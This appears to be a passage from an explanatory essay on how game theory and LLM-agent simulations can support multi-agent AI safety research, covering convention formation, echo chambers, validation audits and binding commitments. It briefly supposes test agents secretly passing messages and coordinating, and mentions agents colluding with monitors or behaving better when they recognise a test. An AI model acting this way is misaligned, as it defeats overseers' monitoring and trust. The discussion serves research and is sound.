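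The equilibrium is much more useful as a benchmark than as a prediction. It shows that cooperation in round ten needs an explanation other than the payoffs, and that the crashes in Chicken came from two sensible replies to the same sentence. This works only if the agents understand the game and the payoffs represent what they are trying to achieve. If a game has several equilibria, the researcher has to compare the runs with all of them. If the agents are copies of each other, the researcher should also state beforehand whether the benchmark holds the other agent's choice fixed, because 98 per cent cooperation is a failure if it does and close to ideal if it doesn't. Andric's negotiations have no payoffs, so the equilibrium can't serve as a prediction or a benchmark there.

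How agents respond to a change in incentives is also more informative than how far they are from equilibrium in one version of a game. A researcher could end matches at random, with either a 40 or a 60 per cent chance of another round, so that the two conditions fall on either side of the threshold for cooperation. The researcher could also vary whether the persona is written in prose or in bullets. If changing the chance of another round moved the cooperation rate by 5 percentage points and changing the persona's format moved it by 75, incentives would explain very little of what the agents did.

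## Simulations of many AI agents with no stated game

Some AI safety researchers propose putting large populations of AI agents into open-ended environments, with no payoff table and few limits on what the agents can do. They would then vary the agents or the rules and see which changes lead to trouble.

Their argument starts with how AI could reduce people's control over society. Companies and governments put agents with certain properties in certain positions, and the agents interact with each other and with everyone else. Alignment researchers have mostly worked on the properties of single agents, but the interactions matter too, unless one system soon becomes so much more capable than the rest that only its properties matter.

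Supporters prefer simulation to pure theory because some dynamics may appear only in large, detailed settings that simple models leave out. A simulation can also include the same AI agents that people are worried about. Researchers could test, for example, whether more credible commitments help or harm when agents sometimes make mistakes. Theorists could then try to prove general statements about the factors that mattered. Binmore could accept that last step, since he allowed that simulations may suggest conjectures.

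Supporters concede several obstacles, starting with computing power. If 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day for a simulated month, a single run takes 3 million calls to a language model, and 30 runs of each of ten designs take 900 million. Researchers can therefore try only a few of the possible starting conditions. Someone also has to interpret the logs, probably with the help of other AI systems. A realistic experiment may need internet access, which is dangerous if the agents are capable enough. The results may also shift some probabilities only a little, without revealing any danger that people hadn't already thought of.

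Their biggest worry is that short laboratory runs won't generalise to the long, complicated course of real events. Their partial answer is that AI agents act so fast that they will interact mostly with each other, so a simulation can leave out much of the rest of the world. This is plausible for pricing programs but less so for agents that have to wait for a person's approval.

### How an open-ended simulator works

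Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, uses the format of tabletop role-playing games. Each agent is a language model with a character description and a store of memories. On an agent's turn, the program retrieves memories that seem relevant, and the model describes in ordinary language what the character tries to do. Another language model, called the game master, determines what happens.

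Suppose Alice tries to buy the last loaf in a bakery. The game master checks whether the shop is open and whether she has the money, writes that she buys the loaf, and describes this to any characters who could have seen it. The designer can use ordinary code to track quantities like money, so the game master can't make them up.

Nobody has to list the possible actions in advance. Alice could offer the baker a bribe or open a rival shop, much as the factory managers in the earlier example moved their dumping to nighttime. But the game master determines whether the bribe works by assessing what is plausible, so it sets payoffs that nobody wrote down. If bribes succeed 80 times out of 100 with one model as game master and 20 with another, the amount of corruption in the simulated town depends partly on which model is used. A researcher can test for this by giving different game masters the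 same attempted bribe many times.

### Stand-ins and specimens

LLM agents have two uses in such simulations. They can stand in for people, in which case researchers have to show that the agents behave like people. They can also be studied as AI systems in their own right. Researchers then don't have to show that the agents behave like something else, but they do have to show that the simulated environment is enough like the real setting they want to draw conclusions about.

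| What needs checking | Agents stand in for people | Agents are specimens |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual behaviour** | Do people act this way in the same situation? | Do the agents have the deployed product's model, instructions, memory and tools? |
| **Population** | Do the agents differ from each other as people do? | Does the mix of models, owners and numbers match real use? |
| **Environment and incentives** | Does the setting resemble the real institution? | Does the setting resemble the real deployment? |
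| **Change over time** | Do the agents learn and adapt as people would? | Will the result hold for the next version of the model? |

Using specimens makes the first check much easier, but most of the other checks remain. *Emergence World*, for example, ran on models that people use, but its designers invented the town, the jobs and the energy rules.

Studies that use AI agents as stand-ins for people often fail the first check, which is whether the agents behave like the people they represent. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that if simulated behaviour systematically diverges from human behaviour, the patterns researchers find may be artefacts of the language models.

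Suppose a researcher simulates the race between AI companies by having Claude play Anthropic and GPT play OpenAI. This simulation can be easy to misclassify because the agents are AI systems. They stand in for executives and boards, so the results need checking against how companies behave. The models themselves would be the subject of study only if the researcher wanted to know how they would run a company that had handed its decisions over to them.

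### Twenty-four agents and ten names

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ask whether a population of language models would settle on a shared convention without anyone organising it. They study the agents in their own right and state that these are not proxies for people.

Each population had 24 copies of the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions. The prompt described a game with one other player and never mentioned a population.

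In tests of four models (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), all the agents in a population ended up using the same letter. Three models did so within 15 rounds of the population, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached consensus. The success rate over time followed the curve of the naming game, an older mathematical model in which simple agents remember words and drop the losing ones after a match.

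This experiment does have a stated game, but only for two players at a time, and no payoff rewards agreement across the whole population. If a share x of the other agents use a letter, an agent that picks it expects

100x − 50(1 − x) = 150x − 50 points.

The most popular letter is always the best choice, so each of the ten possible conventions is an equilibrium once everyone has adopted it, and all ten give the same payoff. A coordination game therefore explains why a convention would last, but not how the agents reach one or which letter they choose.

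In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time if their first interaction was a match, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it wasn't. If they always did this, a Q player and an M player who met would swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. The population can therefore reach consensus only if agents sometimes depart from this rule.

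They did depart from it, in a way that favoured M. Among agents that had failed to match twice, those whose latest partner had played M chose M 85 per cent of the time, and those whose latest partner had played Q chose M 55 per cent of the time. So when two such agents have just failed to match each other, they will choose M an average of 1.40 times between them on their next turns. If they merely swapped choices, they would choose M exactly once between them, so each such meeting tends to increase M's share.

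With an empty memory, the same model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result collective bias, because agents that seem unbiased alone produce a biased population. They conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in individual agents. However, the figures of 85 and 55 per cent come from showing one model different histories, so a researcher who knew which histories to try could have found the bias without running a population.

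### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started populations with full agreement on one of two letters and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. An ordinary agent that knew everyone's choices would switch only if more than half the population used the other letter.

Agents with short memories can tip sooner. Suppose each ordinary agent plays whichever letter most of its last five partners played. If c is the committed share of a large population and s is the share of all choices that go to the new letter, then s settles where

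s = c + (1 − c) × [10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵].

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least three of five partners played the new letter. The new letter stalls at about 23 per cent of choices when 16 per cent of agents are committed to it, but takes over at 17 per cent, because agents that meet several committed partners adopt it and spread it to the rest. Both calculations use the same payoffs, but changing the rule for how agents respond to them moves the tipping point from 50 per cent to 17 per cent.

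The measured tipping points ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. The tipping point also depended on which letter the population had agreed on. Neither calculation can produce that difference, because the payoffs are the same for both letters. With Llama 3.1, a population that had agreed on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents, even though the payoffs made that agreement a Nash equilibrium. The agreement broke down because agents sometimes tried the other letter and were biased towards it.

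The comparison between models is imperfect because the Llama 3 population was twice as large as the others and its agents remembered three interactions instead of five. Still, a safety researcher couldn't safely assume that the number of malicious agents needed to change a group's norms would be the same from one version of Llama to the next.

### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may only be repeating what they learned in training. The literature on coordination games is probably in the training data, so a model could recognise the set-up and reproduce the published result.

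Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked questions about the rules. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the matched name. Fewer predicted that the population would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the code makes agents keep only the last matched name, so it is trivial that agents repeat it.

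Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the updating rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that agreement within pairs is not agreement across a population. They asked the models whether they were facing one player or many, and the models always answered one. An agent that believed this and kept using its first successful letter would make consensus harder to reach, because different pairs start with different letters.

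The swapping example supports them. Neither repeating after a match nor copying after a mismatch produces a convention, so a model that had only memorised those two moves would not have reached one. Training data also can't easily explain why M beats Q, or why a committed minority can reverse a consensus that the textbook strategy would preserve. But the reply does not fully rule out leakage, because a model trained on text about coordination may still be quicker to look for a common letter than a person who hasn't read about it.

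How much leakage matters depends on what the agents are for. If they stand in for people, an agent trained on text about the experiment is a poor subject. (Barrie and Törnberg point out that people can have this problem too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.) If the agents are themselves being studied, the deployed product will have been trained on the same data, and whatever the model has learned about coordination is part of the behaviour under study. Leakage then threatens the experiment mainly if the model recognises the test but wouldn't recognise a similar situation in real use.

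### An echo chamber with fixed opinions

The persona experiments in the previous section came from a study that also simulated a social network. Ye and colleagues gave each of 100 agents a short biography and a position on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Agents had about eight neighbours on average. In each of 15 rounds, an agent had a 30 per cent chance of being active. Active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The opinions and the network were fixed during each run.

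Ye and colleagues varied how much neighbours resembled each other at the start, measured as the correlation between their positions (0 means no relation and 1 means neighbours always agree). When they raised the correlation from 0.02–0.10 to 0.12–0.20, the share of reposts and replies between agents on the same side rose from 0.462 to 0.542. A further increase to 0.22–0.30 left the share almost unchanged, at 0.538.

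Ye and colleagues describe this as a shift from mostly cross-group exposure to something like an echo chamber, because the share passes one half. That threshold is rather arbitrary. With three equally large and active groups (against, neutral and for), agents who ignored each other's opinions would interact with their own group only a third of the time. The study also reports a measure that corrects for how active each group is and equals zero when agents mix at random. It was 0.142 in the least clustered network and rose to 0.247 and 0.287 in the more clustered ones. The agents therefore favoured their own side in all three networks, and more strongly when the starting network was more clustered.

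The correction matters even more for another of their tests, which changed who held the best-connected positions. When supporters of regulation held them, 76 per cent of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 69 per cent when opponents did. The corrected measure showed no significant difference. When one group is popular, the share of same-side interactions can be high even if agents have no preference for their own side. If one group accounts for 80 per cent of the activity and two others for 10 per cent each, random mixing alone gives a same-side share of 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66 per cent.

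Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised the share slightly, from 0.542 to 0.568. Changing how often agents were active or how much they remembered made no significant difference.

Ye and colleagues don't regard the effect of the starting network as a sign of fragility. Agents' initial connections should affect whom they talk to, so researchers can use the result to work out where a claim about echo chambers applies. Ye and colleagues also found that bullet points can change how often agents cooperate, but that effect is different because bullet points have nothing to do with the mechanism being studied.

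None of this required payoffs, but a researcher advising a social media company would soon need something like them. Suppose the company rearranges the network so that each user has four neighbours on the other side. A simulation with a fixed network would show the benefit lasting forever. But if users dislike what they read and drop a fifth of those links every month, only about one of the four is left after six months. To predict that, the researcher has to know what users want from the network and let the simulated users act on it.

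### The dispute over validation

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations with LLM agents and found that many relied entirely on someone's judgement that the agents were believable. They conclude that even the most rigorous studies didn't adequately show that the output was accurate enough for the model's purpose.

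Believability is especially weak evidence when the agents are language models. Developers train these models on human writing, so their conversations tend to sound plausible whether or not the simulation has the right social mechanism. A lifelike conversation would have been more surprising, and so better evidence, in older simulations, whose agents were not trained on human writing.

Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. More realistic agents can make a simulation harder to learn from. Nobody can fully trace why a language model gives a particular answer, whereas Schelling's households followed one rule that anyone could read. Models may also portray social groups as stereotypes, or reproduce events from their training data when the modeller wants them to generate something new.

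Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose six requirements for simulations that support claims about human society. In the September 2026 version of the paper, they check 576 studies from 350 papers against these requirements. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each one, excluding studies that didn't include enough information to judge.

| Requirement | All studies | Strategic games | Open-ended societies |
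|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents have different backgrounds** | 85.4 | 80.2 | 100 |
| **Agents respond to each other** | 92.6 | 92.3 | 100 |
| **Agents keep and update memories** | 83.5 | 86.8 | 100 |
| **Instructions don't dictate the result** | 46.7 | 45.7 | 37.5 |
| **Models can't identify the experiment** | 37.7 | 17.3 | 87.5 |
| **Researchers compare results with human data** | 36.1 | 32.3 | 0 |

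Overall, 91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one requirement. This is less bad than it sounds, because each study had six requirements to meet. If studies met each requirement 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 74 per cent would still fail at least one. The rows for individual requirements are therefore more informative than the overall figure.

The last column covers only ten studies, but it fits the expectation that a model easily recognises a Prisoner's Dilemma and rarely recognises an invented town. Models are less likely to recognise a more open-ended simulation, but its results are harder to check. People have played the Prisoner's Dilemma in thousands of experiments, while nobody has human data from the invented town.

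When Zhou and colleagues repeated five well-known kinds of experiment under their requirements, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed. In some studies, the prompt had more or less specified the result. One earlier study of fake news prompted its simulated agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias" and then examined how their beliefs converged.

An equilibrium is an idealised model, so comparing results only with an equilibrium doesn't satisfy the last requirement. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless call agreement with theory a necessary first step, which seems too strong. People often refuse low offers in the Ultimatum Game, so agents that accepted them, as the theory predicts, would be worse stand-ins for people than agents that didn't. The equilibrium is still useful to calculate because it shows what the incentives alone would produce, but it can't replace data about people.

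Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the approach in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They identify five challenges, all of which they consider tractable, and argue that careful methods and future advances in AI could make simulations useful for social science. The audit doesn't refute this, because it counts what researchers have done so far, and a careful researcher could avoid most of the failures in the table.

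The progress that Anthis and colleagues are counting on may make at least one of the problems worse, because newer models seem better at recognizing the purpose of a simulation. Six recent models identified it correctly 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.8 per cent for older models in a pilot study. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable and the trend may not be real.

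Zhou and colleagues limit these requirements to claims about people, and some of them change when the AI agents are themselves the subject of study. Twenty-four identical agents are an accurate model of a company that runs 24 copies of one assistant, though they are a poor model of a village. Researchers need to compare such a simulation with records from real deployments instead of human data. It still matters whether agents recognize that they are in a test, because those that do may behave better than they would at work.

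### What agents do outside planned simulations

Developers may also learn by accident how agents interact. Suppose a company gives a thousand agents the same test, intending each to work alone, and later discovers from the logs that hundreds found a way to pass messages and worked together.

Such an incident would show that large numbers of agents can communicate and act together even when their developer means to keep them apart, and nobody would have to ask whether a simulated environment was realistic enough. It would also be a warning about simulation design. In the echo-chamber experiment, the network fixed who could contact whom. A simulation of isolated agents built the same way could never produce this coordination.

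The incident would be much weaker evidence about causes. If most of the messages were about the test's scoring, the scoring probably mattered, but one incident couldn't show whether the agents would have behaved the same way under different scoring, with a different model, or in a group of 50. It also couldn't show how common such behaviour is, because the company would find the same logs whether this happens in one large test out of ten or one out of a thousand.

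Public platforms offer observations on a larger scale. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted attention in January 2026, the agents have real owners with different purposes, a kind of variety that laboratory populations lack. Researchers could use records from such a platform to check common simulation assumptions, such as how many agents reply to each other, how many run on the same model and how long conversations last.

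The records are hard to interpret. If hundreds of agents start writing about the same idea, they may be influencing each other. They may also be responding alike to the same news because they run on the same model, or their owners may have told them to write about it. Comparing agents that saw an earlier post with similar agents that didn't would help to separate influence from the other explanations, but only if the platform records what each agent saw. Even then, the records wouldn't include the owners' private instructions.

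With a copy of the platform, a researcher could show a post to a random half of the agents and keep the instructions and models the same in both halves. If the post's idea spread equally in both, influence would be a poor explanation for the spread. The experiment can't establish whether the copy has roughly the right mix of agents and activity, so the researcher would need to check that against observations from the real platform.

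## What a study must supply before it bears on AI safety

An experiment on a copied platform could show that agents pick up ideas from each other's posts. What else it needs depends on whether someone uses it to claim that a harmful idea can spread this way, that the posts cause the spread, or that hiding some posts would stop it. The table lists the requirements for each kind of claim.

| | Existence claim | Mechanism claim | Policy claim |
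|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypothesis** | These agents reach the outcome in at least 1 run in 100 | A named cause makes the outcome more common | An intervention reduces a harm in real use by a stated amount |
| **Refuting result** | No case in 300 runs | The outcome is just as common without the cause | New records from real use show a smaller reduction, or none |
| **Data** | Full logs from a verified program | Runs that change only the suspected cause, with several models and wordings | The same, plus records from real use that played no part in building the model |
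| **Suitable models** | Any, including open-ended simulations | One-shot and repeated games, games with a changing state, evolutionary models, empirical games | Empirical games and games with a changing state, plus open-ended simulations to look for ways round the rule |
| **Equilibrium analysis** | Required if the outcome is defined by an equilibrium, as collusion is; otherwise useful | Required if the cause is an incentive; otherwise useful | Required wherever anyone can calculate or estimate an equilibrium |

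The existence claim includes a rate because no number of runs could refute a claim that something is merely possible. If the true rate were 1 in 100, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases in 300 runs.

Policy claims need the most theory, because agents may change their behaviour when the rules change (the Lucas critique).

The kind of model also limits what theory can contribute. In a game with a changing state, each round's actions change the situation in the next, as when one company builds a lead in an AI race.

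| Model class | What it can show | Equilibrium analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot and repeated games** | Whether agents respond to known incentives | Required, and usually easy |
| **Games with a changing state** | How leads, stocks or reputations build up | Useful, but exact only in small cases |
| **Evolutionary models** | Which strategies spread from a given mix | Useful for finding resting points and checking the code |
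| **Empirical games** | Whether agents would switch among the listed strategies | Required, since solving the table is the purpose |
| **Open-ended simulations** | Behaviour that nobody listed in advance | Unavailable until someone assigns payoffs |

A researcher who sees something alarming in an open-ended simulation can often rebuild that episode as a small game and study its causes there.

### TRAILS and the Audit Card

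Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), a checklist for finding out whether a result depends on choices that shouldn't matter. They illustrate it with their experiments on persona formats and echo chambers.

TRAILS separates design changes from wording changes. A design change alters the simulation itself, and the taxonomy lists eight kinds:

- the language model and its settings
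- the agents' personas and goals
- how agents reason and update their beliefs
- what they remember
- the rules for interacting
- how any intervention works
- the structure of the environment
- the size and make-up of the population

A wording change alters only how the program presents the simulation's design to the language model. The five kinds are changes to layout, the order and placement of instructions, the choice of words, the way the prompt shows past events, and the sequence of otherwise identical interactions. For example, calling the agents Alice and Bob instead of A and B is a wording change, while giving them longer memories is a design change.

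It isn't always clear whether a change to a persona alters only its wording. Ye and colleagues list "left" and "Democrat" as alternative wordings, but many people on the left are not Democrats, so this substitution may well change who the agent represents.

To use the Social Simulation Audit Card, researchers start by stating their claim. They choose which changes to test and say which of these ought to affect the claim. Before looking at any results, they fix the models, the number of runs and the standard the claim has to meet. They then report the size of each effect and give one of four verdicts. For the claim that agents cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue, the verdicts might look like this:

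- *Robust*: the claim holds in every version tested.
- *Scope-limited*: it holds only when agents can see earlier rounds, which is a reasonable condition, so the researchers narrow the claim.
- *Implementation-sensitive*: it holds when the persona is in prose and fails when it is in bullets.
- *Inconclusive*: the results are too noisy to tell.

Game theory helps decide which changes to a simulation ought to matter. Ye and colleagues tested a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that called the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and they count this framing as relevant to claims about cooperation. That is sensible if the claim is about how agents respond to moral language. But the labels don't change the players, moves or payoffs, so the framing should be irrelevant to a claim about incentives. A large effect would count against such a claim.

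A change that has no visible effect in one study may have one in the next. In their position paper, Ye and colleagues found that how often agents were active had no significant effect on the echo chamber, but warned that this did not prove robustness. In their follow-up, it had a significant effect with all four model families. Feed size mattered for GPT-5.2 in the position paper but not in the follow-up. Differences in set-up may explain these reversals, but someone who read only one of the papers would have had the wrong list of things to check.

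Testing agents individually isn't enough either. Interaction increased the effect of the persona's format in three of the four models and reduced it by about 9 percentage points in DeepSeek, so the audit has to cover the full simulation.

A verdict of "implementation-sensitive" may itself be a safety finding. If companies will deploy the agents as a product, some customers will write their instructions in prose and others in bullets. An agent that cooperates only when its instructions are in prose is a problem the developer would want to know about. One ordinary prompt that sets off dangerous behaviour is enough to support the claim that the behaviour can occur, even if nine other prompts don't set it off.

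### The objections to auditing

Ye and colleagues want researchers to audit a simulation more thoroughly when they make stronger claims from it. Even when researchers use a simulation only to suggest ideas, they should show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Claims about mechanisms require checks on the agents, their memory, the interaction rules, the environment and how researchers measure the outcome. Policy claims need the most thorough audit, because readers may treat simulated effects as predictions. Researchers should also check more when the simulation is more open-ended or the stakes are higher.

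An obvious objection is the cost. Using four language models covers one of the 13 kinds of choice in the taxonomy. Testing one alternative for each of the other 12, plus the original, requires 13 versions, and running each version 30 times on each model gives 1,560 runs. A ten-round game between two agents would then need 31,200 calls to a language model, which most laboratories could afford. The simulated month with 1,000 agents described in the previous section would need about 4.7 billion. Testing changes one at a time could also miss two changes that matter only in combination, and trying every combination would take 491,520 runs.

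Ye and colleagues reply that researchers don't have to test everything and can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim. They should try a meaningful range of alternatives for each choice, use several model families before generalizing about LLM agents, and list what they left untested so that others can fill the gaps. This works well for small games but is less convincing for large open-ended simulations, which need the strongest audits by Ye and colleagues' own standard and are the least practical to audit. A laboratory that can't audit such a simulation can still report that something happened, without claiming to know why.

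Some critics object that LLM agents aren't human, so simulations should only be used to generate hypotheses, however robust the results are. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use such simulations to test public health measures and platform rules, and that a claim that survives an audit deserves more weight than one that doesn't, even if it remains weaker than evidence from human subjects. The objection is much weaker when the study is about AI agents themselves. Even then, a robust result may not hold in deployment, because every version of the simulation in the audit may share the same unrealistic environment.

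### A hierarchy of evidence

Medical researchers give the most weight to evidence that a treatment works in ordinary life, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and consistency with existing theory. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Concordia, adapts this ranking to simulations with language models.

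Their gold standard is a correct prediction about new data that could not have influenced the model's parameters or its basic design. If the prediction is about an intervention, someone has to try the intervention in real life or find a natural experiment that isn't in the language model's training data. Weaker evidence includes agreement with theory, such as customers in a simulated market buying less when prices rise, and agreement with data from situations only loosely similar to the one of interest.

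Vezhnevets and colleagues also recommend comparing models with each other, since showing that one model is better than another is easier than showing that either is trustworthy. They recommend robustness checks too, but insist that no amount of them can replace a test on new data. A simulation that only helps researchers decide what to study next can rest on less evidence than one that guides decisions with real consequences.

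This ranking is about whether a simulation's results carry over to the world, and agreement with game theory is poor evidence of that. Theory has other uses in a study, such as working out what a hypothesis predicts and catching mistakes in the program.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) apply the ranking to their own simulation of the market around AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Each month, six simulated AI companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. An evaluator publishes scores, customers choose products, investors allocate money, and a regulator responds to incidents. Language models make the decisions for the companies, investors and regulator, and fixed rules govern the rest.

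Dave and colleagues tested whether keeping a benchmark's questions and scoring private would bring its scores closer to customers' satisfaction. The gap between scores and satisfaction was smaller with fully private benchmarks than with fully public ones in 10 of 13 cases, and larger in the other three.

Changing a benchmark's weights can widen or narrow the gap between a model's score and customer satisfaction, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a company's model scores 70 for reasoning and 40 for medical knowledge. A public medical benchmark weights knowledge at 65 per cent and reasoning at 35 per cent, so the model scores 50.5. The private version weights the two equally, perhaps because its questions need more reasoning, and the model scores 55. If customer satisfaction is 45, the gap grows from 5.5 to 10. If it is 60, the gap shrinks from 9.5 to 5, because the public score was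 too low.

Dave and colleagues place these results on the lower rungs because there was no real market to compare them with. The results are supported only by consistency with theory, comparisons between models and robustness checks. When simple rules replaced the language models, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of the language models produced the result, but it doesn't test the scoring formula, which both versions share. The choice of benchmarks also mattered. In rule-based runs with a different opening set, two of the three gaps that had widened, those for clinical and legal reasoning, never widened. The finding would probably count as scope-limited on the Audit Card.

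Dave and colleagues chose simulation partly because formal game-theoretic models become intractable as actors, private information and feedback multiply. That is a fair reason for not solving the whole market. But a formula gave the correct direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks when they used the companies' capabilities at the end of the runs, though it was wrong on three when they used the capabilities from the start. They needed the simulation to find out how the companies' investments would shift, and could have worked out most of the rest with algebra. They call the simulation a hypothesis generator and say it does not predict any real market.

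### How far a result should move belief

Suppose someone starts out thinking that a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. A study then reports the result the hypothesis predicts. If the result had a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false, the new belief is

0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 57 per cent.

The study has changed little, because the result would probably have appeared anyway. An audit can help by identifying which results are reliable. The numbers in the table are invented.

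| What the study reports | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The result, with no audit** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| **The result, and it survives an audit** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| **The result, but it fails the audit** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |

A result that survives the audit is much stronger evidence, even though the audit also rejects some results when the hypothesis is true. Belief in the hypothesis rises to 86 per cent because a result is much less likely to survive if the hypothesis is false. If 95 per cent of results survived whether or not the hypothesis was true, the belief would stay at 57 per cent.

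Comparing the agents' behavior with a known equilibrium can expose some of the faulty studies. Suppose that in 40 of every 100 studies like this one, the agents misread the payoffs in a way that produces the predicted result whether or not the hypothesis is true. These studies then contribute 0.4 to both the 0.8 and the 0.6.

The researchers can add a control game, such as the altered Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which cooperating always yields the higher payoff. Neither selfish nor generous agents have a reason to defect, so any that do have probably misread the payoffs. If this control catches every faulty study and the researchers discard all that fail it, the probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.2, and belief rises to 67 per cent.

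The control helps because subtracting the same amount from both probabilities raises the ratio between them from 4:3 to 2:1. If it catches only half the faulty studies, belief rises to just 60 per cent. Reaching 86 per cent would take other checks, such as testing different wordings and models, to remove results with other faults.

### Binding commitments from start to finish

Some safety researchers hope that AI agents will avoid costly conflicts if they can make binding commitments. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) explains why they might. He thinks the most plausible reasons rational opponents fight are that they have private information or can't commit to a settlement.

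One of his examples is a disputed territory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is worth 100 to each of two countries, that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that each side would lose 20 by fighting. The stronger country expects 40 from a war and the weaker one 20. If they instead gave the territory to the winner of a simulated war with the same odds, they would expect 60 and 40. But the loser of the simulation would get nothing, and would expect more from starting a real war. The plan works only if both countries can bind themselves to accept the outcome.

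Commitments can also cause conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to be the first to throw away the steering wheel in full view of the other. If both do it at once, they crash. Clifton asks when being able to see each other's commitments makes these races to commit safer or worse. He also asks which kinds of commitment lead to good outcomes, noting that the law enforces contracts but doesn't usually let someone arrange to be jailed for failing to carry out a threat.

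*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, raises the question of which kind of equilibrium suits AI agents. Standard refinements that exclude empty threats may be too narrow for agents that can credibly commit to carrying out their threats. The institute also wants ways to stop agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them, and binding promises might make such collusion easier.

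A hypothetical study of whether binding commitments reduce costly conflict could start with Clifton's payoffs for Chicken:

| | Other gives way | Other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go ahead** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the agents have no cue for which of them should give way, the natural benchmark is the equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. In that equilibrium, each goes ahead 10 per cent of the time, so they crash in 1 per cent of matches.

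Now suppose that each agent can lock in "go ahead" before the match, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. An agent that hasn't locked in sees whether the other has, and gives way if so. If each agent locks in with probability *q*, an agent earns 1 − 11*q* on average by locking in and −*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) by waiting. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.109. Both agents then lock in, and crash, in 1.2 per cent of matches. Crashes in which neither agent locked in add another 0.8 per cent.

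| Commitment allowed | Predicted crash rate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1% |
| **Locking in "go ahead", both at the same time** | 2% |
| **Locking in "go ahead", one agent before the other** | 0% |
| **An agreement to give way that binds only if both sign** | 0% |

So the original hypothesis is too broad, because in this equilibrium one kind of binding commitment doubles the crashes and others eliminate them. The researchers can find this out before running any simulations.

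Letting one agent commit first also looks better in the table than it is. The agent that commits first takes a point from the other every time, so both have a reason to race. And if the second agent overlooks the commitment 3 times in 100 and goes ahead, the crash rate is 3 per cent, three times the rate with no commitments. Hammond and colleagues list mistaken commitments and extortion among the risks of multi-agent systems, and limits on commitment power among the possible remedies.

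A narrower hypothesis would be that an agreement that binds only if both agents sign will at least halve the crash rate, compared with the same agreement without enforcement. This comparison separates the effect of enforcement from the effect of talking. To enforce the agreement, the program has to carry out the promised moves itself. In the GT-HarmBench stories, contracts existed only as text, and crashes became far more common.

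The program makes a crash impossible once both agents have signed, so the absence of crashes in those matches is built in. The study measures only how often agents sign and what they do after a refusal. If they sign in 70 per cent of matches but crash in 20 per cent of the rest, the overall crash rate is 6 per cent, no better than in the stories without contracts.

The agents should be models that companies actually deploy, from at least four developers, and the researchers should pair each model with a copy of itself and with the other models. Before playing, each model should answer questions about the rules and payoffs and play the control game. Pham and colleagues add two useful precautions in their AI race. They treat a whole race as one observation because decisions within it depend on each other, and they mark a race as contaminated if an agent gives even one unreadable reply, because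 the move substituted for that reply affects everything that follows. Both precautions would also suit matches with several rounds.

Crashes may be rare, so the study could need many matches. The researchers would need about 2,300 matches in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a crash rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. A few dozen would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in GT-HarmBench.

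The researchers should then vary the wording, for example by renaming the moves and reversing the order of the options, and check that the effect remains. They should also vary features that ought to change the result, such as the payoffs. If the penalty for a crash is 4 points instead of 10, the equilibrium crash rate without commitments rises from 1 to about 6 per cent, so agents that respond to incentives should crash more often. Another version could include a third party who gains when the two agents compete, such as a customer of two sellers. If signing the agreement leaves the customer paying more, the agents have avoided a conflict by colluding.

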